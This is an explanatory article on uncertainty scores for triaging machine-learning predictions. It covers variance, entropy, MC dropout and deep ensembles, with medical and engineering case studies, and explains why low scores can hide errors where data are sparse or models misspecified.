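# Uncertainty scores for judging single predictions: predictive variance, entropy and ensemble disagreement, and why they can fail where training data are sparse

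## What are uncertainty scores, and how do they decide which predictions get checked?

An uncertainty score is a number that a machine-learning system produces with each prediction to indicate how far a user can trust it. The prediction may be a diagnosis, a price or the air pressure on a car body. Common scores are the predictive variance, the predictive entropy and the disagreement among several models trained on the same data. Some researchers call these scores uncertainty proxies because they stand in for the size of the error, which nobody can observe at the moment of decision. Users mainly rely on them for triage, in which the system accepts predictions with low scores and sends those with high scores to a person or to a slower, more exact method.

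In standard breast-cancer screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of how many of those readings a computer could take over. An AI model gave each of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. The score was the entropy of that probability for the most suspicious region of the image. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50%. If the score was low, the model's decision stood; otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as before. The researchers chose their thresholds on half of the data and tested this rule on the other half.

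The model's prediction alone determined the result for 38% of the examinations. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and the rate of women called back for further tests also barely changed. The rule would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, in a 52-year-old woman whose images received a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain. The model on its own would also have missed cancers in two other women, but their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule would have sent both to the radiologists.

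### Loss, tolerance and the threshold

In triage, the user does not retrain the predictor and can only decide, for each input, whether to act on its output. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, define the realized loss from acting on it as Z = L(g(X), Y), where g is the predictor, X the input, Y the true outcome and L a function that measures how bad an error is. L could be the squared error, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or a measure specific to the job. The tolerance, τ, is the loss above which the user considers an error unacceptable, such as a clinically meaningful deviation. The user wants losses above τ to be rare among the accepted predictions, but Z is known only once the true outcome is, so the user needs the score to decide which predictions to accept before then.

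A review budget can set the threshold: if staff can check a tenth of the cases, it is the score that a tenth of the cases exceed. The threshold can instead be derived from the losses assigned to wrong answers and abstentions, and the usual reference for this is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the likelier of two classes has probability p, predicting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is better whenever 1 − p exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the rule predicts the positive class if its probability is above 0.8, predicts the negative class if that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action, so an estimate only has to fall on the correct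 side of the threshold. With two classes, entropy rises and falls with 1 − p, so an entropy threshold of about 0.72 bits would give the same decisions.

*An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats the budget version of the problem for machines that read printed characters, seeking the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may abstain, traces the field back only to 1970. Chow's rule from that year takes the class probabilities as given, but nobody has them in practice. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a working system has to derive its confidence from the predictor itself, and the quality of the rejections then depends heavily on the quality of that confidence estimate.

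### Ranking and calibration

Five invented insurance claims show how people judge an uncertainty score. For each claim, a model predicts the car's repair cost in hundreds of euros and gives a standard deviation as the uncertainty score. The insurer tolerates errors of up to 5, or 500 euros.

| Claim | Uncertainty score | Actual error | Above tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | no |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | no |
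| C | 0.2 | 3 | no |
| D | 0.3 | 8 | yes |
| E | 0.5 | 10 | yes |

Ranking is how well the score orders cases from smallest error to largest, regardless of the score's scale. The ranking here is decent but flawed, because claim B has the second-highest score but the second-smallest error.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If the positives are the errors above tolerance, D and E, and the negatives are A, B and C, the score orders five of the six pairs correctly, all except D and B. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, whereas random scores would give 0.5 on average. Many studies report an AUROC in which the positives are unfamiliar inputs instead of errors. This measures how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs, which is different from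 detecting errors because a model may do well on an unfamiliar input and badly on a familiar one.

A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate or average loss among them. If the insurer accepts all five claims, the average error is 4.8. Sending claim E for review lowers it to 3.5. Sending claim B, which has the next-highest score, raises it to 4.0, because B's prediction was good and D's larger error remains among the accepted predictions. A perfect ranking would have put D second, leaving an average of 2.0 after two reviews. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the curve would, on average, stay flat at 4.8 however many claims the insurer reviewed.

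Calibration means that the stated uncertainty matches the error rates or sizes observed later. For a classifier, nine in ten of the predictions with a stated probability of 90% should be right. For the insurance model, the errors should be about as large as the standard deviations suggest, but they are far larger. Dividing each error by its standard deviation and taking the root mean square gives about 17, where a calibrated model would give 1, so reading these scores as error bars would be badly misleading. Multiplying every score by 17 corrects the scale without changing the ranking, the AUROC or the risk-coverage curve.

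Real models can be in the same position, though less drastically. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, studied networks at NVIDIA that stand in for slow engineering simulations. On car shapes like those used in training, one model's errors were 4.3 times as large as its stated uncertainty by the same root-mean-square measure. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was still 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. A team could therefore have used the score as it stood to choose a fixed number of predictions to review, but would have needed to rescale it on held-out data before comparing it with a tolerance in physical units.

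### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome itself is noisy, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because of limited knowledge of the right model, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. If a coin has come up heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, the uncertainty about the next toss is almost entirely aleatoric. A bent coin that nobody has tossed yet also has epistemic uncertainty, most of which a few hundred tosses would remove.

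These two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses in triage. If the epistemic part is large, collecting more examples of that kind should help, and a reviewer with experience the model lacks may also help. If the uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, a reviewer with the same information may do no better than the model.

Not every error fits the scheme neatly. Hendrickx and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining differently, into ambiguity and novelty. Novelty means that the input is too unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity covers overlapping classes, but also models of the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. More data will not remove the line's error, even though nothing about the outcome is random. Tangsali and colleagues met the same problem with their simulations, which always return the same result for the same input. Their models still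 made errors, and they called the leftover variance "model discrepancy" instead of noise.

### From several predictions to one number

A single network's answer does not show the network's epistemic uncertainty. The standard remedy is to get predictions for the same input from several versions of the model, here called members, and look at their spread, which is called disagreement. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to split total uncertainty into its parts, one based on variance and one on entropy.

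Variance suits numerical predictions. Let member m predict a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². By the law of total variance,

predictive variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

The average noise variance is the aleatoric part of the predictive variance, and the variance of the members' means is the epistemic part. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 1, the combined prediction is 12, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the predictive variance is 5. In many systems the members output only a mean, so the score is just the variance of the means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty and leaves out the noise.

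For classifiers the usual measure is entropy. If a model gives class k the probability pₖ, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when each has half. *Predictive entropy* is the entropy of p̄, the class probabilities after averaging over the members, and it measures total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies serves as the aleatoric part. What remains is the *mutual information*:

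mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ)

where pₘ now stands for all the class probabilities of member m. Two members and two classes show how differently these numbers can behave.

| Probability of class 1, by member | Averaged probability | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
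| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both members assign a probability of 0.5, total uncertainty, measured by predictive entropy, is at its maximum of 1 bit, and all of it counts as aleatoric. Members at 0.99 and 0.01 give the same average probability and the same entropy, but here the entropy is high because two confident predictions contradict each other. Mutual information distinguishes these cases, while predictive entropy cannot. The term comes from information theory, and here it measures how much finding out the true class would reveal about which member is right. The true class would settle that question almost completely when the members are at 0.99 and 0.01, but would reveal nothing when both are at 0.5.

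If two ensemble members both give the same class a probability of 0.99, the entropy is low (0.08 bits) and the mutual information is 0, so a triage rule based on either score would accept the prediction. Neither score depends on the true class, so both would be the same if the members were wrong.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the decomposition on an artificial curve with uneven noise, sampling 750 points in three clusters with few points between them. The epistemic part was high where the points were sparse and low where they were dense, but the total uncertainty didn't pick out the sparse stretches because the noise masked them. In a second simulation, of a drifting object with 7,500 recorded moves, the epistemic part was highest in one corner of the map, while the data were scarcest in another. They explain that the motion in the first corner is harder to learn and needs more data. Even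 when the method works as intended, epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on how hard the pattern is to learn as well as on how many examples there are.

Depeweg and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. One setting of the algorithm that approximates this distribution gave a decomposition of uncertainty close to that of the slow reference method, but other settings did not.

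### How MC dropout produces its numbers

The formulas don't specify how to obtain the ensemble's members. The method that takes the least computation is dropout, which was originally used to train neural networks. During each training step, the computer randomly switches off some of the network's units, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of its training examples. After training, engineers normally turn dropout off and use the whole network, which then returns the same output every time for the same input.

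Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when making predictions. Their procedure, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, runs the same input through the network T times, switching off a fresh random selection of units on each pass. The prediction is the average of the T outputs. For a numerical target, the predictive variance is the variance of the T outputs plus a constant noise term. For a classifier, each pass yields a set of class probabilities, and the entropy formulas above apply with passes in place of ensemble members.

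The constant depends on settings such as the strength of the penalty on large weights and the number of training examples. Because it is the same for every input, the order in which triage picks cases depends only on the spread between passes.

One justification for estimating uncertainty by switching off units at random is that it approximates Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the weights, updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution, and averages the predictions over that posterior. The exact calculation is intractable for neural networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training amounts to fitting an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of a statistical model that comes up again below. On this interpretation, each thinned-out network is one draw from a rough posterior,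 and the spread of the draws' predictions roughly estimates epistemic uncertainty.

In one demonstration, they gave a classifier of handwritten digits a "1" at 12 stages of rotation and ran 100 passes at each stage. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images in the middle, the probability of a class varied between passes and could be almost anywhere from 0 to 1, although a single pass might well have given one class a probability near 1. They suggested asking a person to label such inputs, for example when sorting letters by zip code.

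### How deep ensembles produce theirs

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) build a deep ensemble by training several networks of the same design separately and averaging their predictions. They recommend five networks. Each network trains on the whole data set, and the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the examples.

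Older ensemble methods, such as random forests, often train each member on a different resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse, and they note that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They got good results with random starts alone, so the ensemble's members differ only because their training runs settle on different solutions.

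For a numerical target each network has two outputs, a mean and a noise variance, and the training objective rewards it for getting both right. A network that states a small variance and then misses by a wide margin pays a heavy penalty. The ensemble's predictive variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ²

with M the number of networks and μ the average of their means. This is the law of total variance again in a form that is convenient to compute (for the members at 10 and 14 it gives 149 − 144 = 5). Many practitioners skip the variance output and use only the spread of the means. On a toy problem with 20 training points, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this shortcut inferior to learning the variance as well. For classification the ensemble averages the class probabilities, and the scores follow from the entropy formulas.

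### What they cost and why they spread

Methods for producing uncertainty scores differ in where they need extra computation. Tangsali and colleagues list these requirements for their own car-aerodynamics models and for a method based on a Gaussian process.

| Method | Training runs | Stored models | Model evaluations per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 |
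| Gaussian process method | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With enough hardware, dropout passes and ensemble members can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A spread estimated from only a few samples is also imprecise. In an idealized calculation from the same study, the standard deviation has a relative error of about 16% with 20 passes and about 35% with five ensemble members. Two cases with similar scores may therefore swap places in the review queue by chance.

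MC dropout became popular largely because it works on a network already trained with dropout, without changing the network or its training. In Gal and Ghahramani's tests on ten standard regression data sets, its predictive distributions also fitted the test data better than those of two specialized Bayesian methods, and its predictions were at least as accurate on all but one data set.

Ensembles take more computation, but they also improve accuracy. In tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. The ensembles matched or beat MC dropout on most of their measures of uncertainty. The method needs little tuning and also works with network designs that do not use dropout. A team with enough computing power for five training runs had little reason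 not to use it.

### The behaviour people hoped for

The larger hope was that the scores would be higher for inputs unlike the training data. The standard example of this behaviour is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is updated with data. Its main component is the kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, given the distance d between the inputs. A common choice is exp(−d²/2), which equals 1 when d is 0 and approaches 0 as d grows.

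Before any data arrive, this process has a variance of 1 everywhere. Now suppose it receives a single observation with a noise variance of 0.01. The variance that remains at distance d from that observation is

v(d) = 1 − exp(−d²) / 1.01

The term after the minus sign is the amount by which the observation reduces the variance. It equals the kernel squared, divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise. At distance 0 the remaining variance is about 0.01, so the observation removes nearly all the uncertainty. At distance 1 the remaining variance is 0.64. At distance 3 it is 1.000 to three decimal places, so the prediction is as uncertain as it would be with no data.

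With the kernel fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the observed outcomes, so it measures distance from the data rather than error. It is still useful for triage where data are sparse, because it cannot stay low when there are no data nearby.

Gal and Ghahramani expected dropout networks to inherit this property through their link with Gaussian processes, and their first experiment supported this. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions well beyond the end of the record. With dropout switched off, the network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. With MC dropout the prediction was no better, but the standard deviation grew, as it did for a Gaussian process on the same data. The uncertainty kept increasing with distance in networks built from ReLU units,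 a common type, but levelled off in those built from tanh units.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expected the same of ensembles. They wrote that a network trained on one data set and tested on a completely different one should show high uncertainty, since the new inputs would be far from the training data. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters, and the predictive entropy on the letters rose as they added networks to the ensemble.

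Dropout networks and ensembles have nothing like a Gaussian process's kernel to guarantee that their scores rise away from the training data. A Gaussian process compares each new input with the training inputs, or with a summary of them, every time it makes a prediction. Dropout networks and ensembles make no such comparison, as Tangsali and colleagues stress. They keep only their weights after training. Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers in general: a model that learns only how outcomes depend on inputs doesn't learn how common an input is, so it provides no basis for rejecting a novel one. The scores of an ensemble or a dropout network will rise away from the data only if its members happen to give different answers there. In sparse regions, the parts of the input space with few or no training examples, their disagreement may stay low.

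## How well do the scores pick out errors on familiar data?

Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to catch retinal damage, called diabetic retinopathy, before it affects their sight. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) showed in an early large-scale study that MC dropout could help decide which photographs a doctor should see. They trained a network on 35,126 photographs and tested it on 53,576 more from the same collection. Their uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted probability of disease across dropout passes. When they referred the most uncertain 20% of the images, the network was right on at least 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% when they referred a random 20%.

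Clinicians had graded every photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4, so Leibig and colleagues could check which grades had the highest uncertainty scores. The most uncertain images were mostly grades 0 and 1 when "diseased" meant grade 1 or higher, and mostly grades 1 and 2 when it meant grade 2 or higher. Images from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye also tended to get high scores, although the network processed only one eye at a time. At one threshold, these patients' images made up nearly 20% of those referred but only about 8% of the others. A doctor would probably want to see these borderline cases too.

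### Skin lesions in 2026

*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five methods and a plain network on photographs of skin lesions from 18 sources. All used the same underlying network design. The test set had 5,920 images. The table gives the results for telling malignant lesions from the rest. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

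| Method | Error rate | AUROC for errors | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 8.9% | 0.881 | 0.016 |
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 7.4% | 0.889 | 0.012 |
| MC dropout (5 passes) | 7.3% | 0.877 | 0.014 |
| DropConnect (drops weights instead of units) | 7.3% | 0.885 | 0.014 |
| DUQ (distance to typical examples of each class) | 9.1% | 0.879 | 0.017 |
| Flipout (learns a distribution over weights) | 13.2% | 0.842 | 0.034 |

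The ranking is good enough to be useful. Deferring the 20% of cases with the highest ensemble entropy lowered the error rate from 7.4% on all cases to 2.5% on the rest. The deferred cases included about 320 of the 438 errors, so a clinician reviewing those cases would find a mistake in roughly one of every four. About 120 errors would remain among the 4,736 accepted cases.

The methods also largely agreed on which images were difficult. Rank correlations between the entropies of any two methods ranged from 0.54 to 0.91. For each method, Koole and colleagues counted how many of the other four misclassified an image, and entropy generally rose with that count. This check is partly circular because all the methods share a network design and training data. They therefore also tested the methods on 3,289 lesions that they had kept out of training because the archive listed them as indeterminate.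 Every method had higher average entropy on these lesions, and the ensemble's average rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

### Is the extra computation worth it?

The plain network in the table does surprisingly well, with an AUROC within 0.01 of the ensemble's after one training run and with one pass. Most of the ensemble's advantage in AURC comes from making fewer errors. If we rescale AURC so that 0 is a perfect ordering of a model's own errors and 1 is a random one, the published figures give about 0.13 for the ensemble, 0.14 for the plain network and 0.16 for MC dropout.

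A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into class probabilities. The largest of these, the softmax maximum, is the simplest confidence score. Leibig and colleagues found the plain network's probabilities nearly useless for deciding which images to refer. On mild retinopathy, referring up to about 30% of the images by the entropy of those probabilities gave worse results than referring at random, and they concluded that a Bayesian method was necessary.

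Later benchmarks do not support that as a general conclusion. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested a wide range of confidence scores on six image collections and found none from the literature that beat the softmax maximum overall. Their results for a conventional image network, on test images like those in training, show that the choice of score often made little difference. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000.

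| Test images | Softmax maximum, one pass | Maximum of averaged dropout probabilities | Dropout entropy | Dropout mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Objects and animals | 8.19 | 7.79 | 7.89 | 8.19 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 76.9 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.43 | 5.71 |
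| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.91 |

Fifty dropout passes improved error detection substantially on two collections and slightly on the other four. The best score came from averaging the probabilities across passes and taking the maximum. Mutual information, which is supposed to isolate uncertainty about the model itself, was never better than entropy, and on three collections it was worse than a single ordinary pass. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, a 2022 benchmark, similarly found that no advanced score consistently outperformed softmax confidence on medical images.

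Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the softmax maximum look worse than it is. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so those cases can no longer be ranked. With one large network on ten-class photographs, the AUROC for errors was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. Nobody seems to have checked whether rounding contributed to the poor result of 2017.

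The evidence is somewhat stronger for deep ensembles, which their benchmark did not include. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far several scores fell short of a perfect ordering. On photographs sorted into 100 classes, ensembles of five networks came closest. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, improved calibration but barely changed the ordering. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because when people disagree about an image's label, even a model with the true probabilities could not identify which of its predictions would count as wrong.

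The scores that need more computation appear to do much worse in a medical comparison from August 2026. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, predicted lung and colorectal cancer from data on diet, genes and environment in a Singapore health study. They also proposed their own score, egRUE. A second part of the network reconstructs the patient's data, and egRUE is the reconstruction error, with more weight on the features that matter most to the prediction.

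| Score | AURC, lung cancer | AURC, colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| MC dropout | 0.039 | 0.222 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.064 | 0.121 |
| egRUE | 0.015 | 0.044 |

I would not put much weight on these differences.

The results varied greatly between repeated runs, and the standard deviation of the ensemble's lung-cancer figure, 0.088, is larger than the figure itself. Cancer was also rare, at 1.9% and 2.6% of participants. On data with that mix, a rule that never predicted lung cancer would be wrong only 1.9% of the time, compared with the 6.4% average error that the ensemble's AURC represents. The dropout networks and ensembles probably raised many false alarms, so the comparison reflects the quality of the predictors as well as the scores. On blood-cell images, half of them from a different source, the ensemble did better than plain entropy, with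 an AURC of 0.20 against 0.31.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC is a flawed summary because error rates among accepted cases are unsuitable for averaging over thresholds. It proposes a measure that also accounts for how many cases the system accepts. A team that already knows its review budget can skip both measures and compare error rates at that budget.

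### Good ranking with bad calibration

Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, used MC dropout on two networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They tested the networks on 126 patients, with 20 passes per scan, and computed an entropy for each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. By AUROC, entropy picked out wrongly labelled voxels almost equally well in both networks (0.977 and 0.975).

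The two networks differed on the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast dye. The first network's outline overlapped well with the experts' (0.918 on a scale from 0 to 1), and its average entropy was 0.336. The second network's overlap was only 0.714, yet its average entropy was lower, at 0.054. Its entropy was as low for patients whose enhancing tumour it had outlined badly as for those whose tumour it had outlined well. Rescaling the score cannot fix this, because it contains almost no information about which patients need review.

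AUROC can be high despite this failure because most voxels are obvious background. In this study, 98.5% of voxels had a predicted tumour probability below 0.05, and almost any score will rank errors above them. Wong and colleagues also report a calibration error of 0.915 for the second network on enhancing tumour, meaning that its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.915 on average. This is difficult to reconcile with an overlap of 0.714. The calculation inflates the error because it includes tumour voxels that the network confidently missed but excludes healthy voxels that it confidently and correctly classified. The entropy results show the failure without relying on this figure.

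For the first network, entropy did help identify patients whose tumours were segmented less accurately. The quarter of patients with the highest uncertainty had a median whole-tumour overlap of 0.835, compared with 0.925 for the quarter with the lowest.

### Total or epistemic uncertainty?

It may seem natural to refer the cases where the model is most ignorant. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that this is the wrong rule if the aim is to have as few errors as possible among the accepted predictions. They split the expected loss at an input x into two parts:

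T(x) = A(x) + E(x)

A is the loss that the best possible predictor would incur, and E, the regret, is the extra loss from using the actual model. For a fixed number of referrals, the system minimizes the average loss among accepted cases by referring the inputs with the largest T, because referring an input with a smaller T instead would raise that average.

Suppose one image has an expected error of 0.30, made up of 0.28 noise and 0.02 regret, and another has an expected error of 0.15, made up of 0.03 noise and 0.12 regret. Ranking by total uncertainty would select the first image for review, and ranking by epistemic uncertainty would select the second. Which is better depends on what the review can do. A biopsy that reveals the true diagnosis removes the whole expected error, so the first image should be reviewed. An ideal expert looking at the same image can't remove the noise, so expert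 review would reduce the expected error by only 0.02 for the first image but by 0.12 for the second. Risk-coverage curves don't show this difference because they don't account for what happens to a case after referral.

On many data sets the choice of score matters little in practice. Paplhám and colleagues estimated the true A and E from images that many people had labelled. In one collection, with about fifty labels per image, T and E ranked the images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to about 0.5 on some other collections when they trained the networks on the full spread of human labels, which left less regret and proportionally more noise.

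For numerical predictions, *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) compares how well estimated scores rank errors. Averaged over several data sets, total uncertainty scored about 0.32 and its epistemic part about 0.40, where lower is better. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, add that the score should match the loss the user cares about. If every error counts equally, the matching total uncertainty is 1 minus the largest averaged probability, which helps explain why the softmax maximum is so hard to outperform. For the separate task of detecting unfamiliar inputs, they found mutual information best.

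### Why rare failures barely affect the averages

A test set from the same source as the training data has few cases where those data are sparse. Most of its errors therefore probably occur where examples are plentiful but the classes overlap. Entropy is informative there because the network was trained on similar inputs with different labels and learned intermediate probabilities. The retinopathy results fit this explanation, although none of these studies counted errors by the density of the training data.

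Poor scores in a sparse region can have little effect on the AUROC, which equals the share of correct predictions with a lower score than an error, averaged over all errors. Suppose a test set has 9,900 cases in well-covered regions and 100 in a sparse region. In the well-covered regions, the model makes 500 errors, which on average have higher scores than 90% of the correct predictions. In the sparse region, it makes 20 errors, each with a higher score than only 10% of the correct predictions. The AUROC is then (500 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1) / 520, or about 0.87, which still looks respectable and is only slightly below the 0.90 for the 500 errors alone. Yet triage would miss nearly all the errors in the sparse region, where the error rate is about four times as high as elsewhere.

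Noise masked the sparse stretches of Depeweg and colleagues' artificial curve, and it can do so even when the score is perfect for ranking errors. Paplhám and colleagues calculated the expected loss exactly for a curve with one noisy stretch, one stretch with few training points and one where the true function oscillates quickly. When they referred the fifth of inputs with the highest expected loss, most came from the noisy stretch, whereas a detector of unfamiliar inputs selected the sparse one.

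Rare failures can also occur on familiar kinds of input. In the skin-lesion study, entropy stopped rising and dipped for the images that all four of the other methods got wrong, and overconfidence was highest on those images. Koole and colleagues also found that almost all the benign lesions with very low entropy carried a clinician's measurement mark. The networks had apparently learned to treat the mark as a sign of a harmless lesion, although clinicians tend to measure the lesions that concern them. A malignant lesion with such a mark could therefore get a confident benign prediction, and a triage rule based on entropy would accept it.

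## Why can a prediction with low uncertainty still be badly wrong or costly?

A prediction with a low uncertainty score can still lead to a large loss, even where training data are plentiful. The model may be unable to fit the pattern in the data, all the members of an ensemble may make the same error, or the score may not reflect how much harm an error would do.

### A model that cannot fit the pattern

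Suppose the outcome at input x is Y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true mean and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ²(x). For a prediction g(x), the squared error is

(Y − g(x))² = ε² + 2ε(f(x) − g(x)) + (f(x) − g(x))²

Averaging over the noise turns the first term into σ²(x) and the second into zero, which leaves

expected squared error = σ²(x) + (f(x) − g(x))²

The noise part of a predictive variance estimates the first term. Ensemble disagreement is meant to estimate the second, but it only measures how much g(x) varies between ensemble members. If every member is wrong in the same way, disagreement is small even though the second term is large.

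Suppose the outcome is exactly x², with no noise, for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each member of an ensemble fits a straight line. The data are symmetric around 0, so the best slope is 0, and the best constant is the average of x², which is 1/3. With ample data, every member predicts about 1/3 for every input. Noise and disagreement are near zero, but the outcome at x = 1 is 1, so the error there is about 2/3.

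More data makes the score more misleading. If each member trained on its own random sample of 100 points, the members' predictions at x = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 10,000 points each, the standard deviation would be about 0.007, but the error would still be about 2/3.

Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true pattern. Barreto and colleagues illustrate it with a straight-line model whose losses are large where the outcome hardly varies, so even the outcome's true standard deviation would predict the loss poorly.

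Misspecification is common where a fast model stands in for a slow simulation. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, consider simulations that return almost the same result every time, with far more data than the model has parameters. As data accumulate, Bayesian regression converges on the single best parameter setting, so the uncertainty about the parameters vanishes even though the model still doesn't fit. In one test, they fitted a quadratic curve to 100 points on a sine wave. Even a band of three standard deviations, which nominally covers 99.7% of outcomes, was much too narrow for the errors.

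Materials scientists have this problem with machine-learned interatomic potentials, which replace quantum-mechanical calculations for predicting the energies of groups of atoms and the forces between them. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, argue that the main uncertainty in many such models comes from misspecification, not from a lack of data. *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also identifies misspecification as the primary source of error. Perez and colleagues say that ensembles are typically overconfident here because, with so little noise, their members differ appreciably only if training can end in several distinct solutions.

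Swinburne and Perez's remedy uses the training errors. For each training point, it finds the parameters that match that point exactly and fit the rest as well as possible. In the x² example, the best line through the point at x = 1 is 0.5 + 0.5x. Every training point has a line that matches it, so the range of the lines' predictions cannot shrink to 1/3. Perez and colleagues applied the method to a model of tungsten with about 130,000 training values. The range of predictions from 500 sampled models missed the true energy in only 2.1% of test cases and the true force in 3.3%. Some ranges were too wide, and for surface energies the spread was about four times the actual errors.

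Neural networks can have this problem even though they can approximate almost any function. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that training on finite data also requires regularization, meaning constraints that favour simpler solutions, and that these can pull every network away from the truth in the same direction. They trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates steeply with almost no noise below x = 0.4 and is smooth but noisy above it. The ensemble got the steep part systematically wrong, but its disagreement there stayed low. That part did contain training data, about 18% of the points by the formula they used to draw the inputs.

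However, the ensemble's estimate of the noise was too high in the steep part, because the networks had learned to predict a large variance wherever they made large errors, whatever the reason. Ranking cases by total predictive variance may therefore still catch errors from misfit, but ranking them by disagreement would miss them. Anyone who takes the noise estimate and the disagreement literally would wrongly conclude that a better model could not help.

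*DEUP* (2021) argues that such bias should count as epistemic uncertainty, because a network's effective capacity grows with its training data. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for this bias separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge, and treating existing epistemic scores as lower bounds. Such a score can justify sending a case for review but not accepting it, because the true uncertainty may be higher.

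### An error that every member shares

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how disagreement relates to squared error. Let fₘ be the prediction of member m, f̄ the average of the members' predictions and y the true outcome. Each member's error splits into two parts:

fₘ − y = (fₘ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

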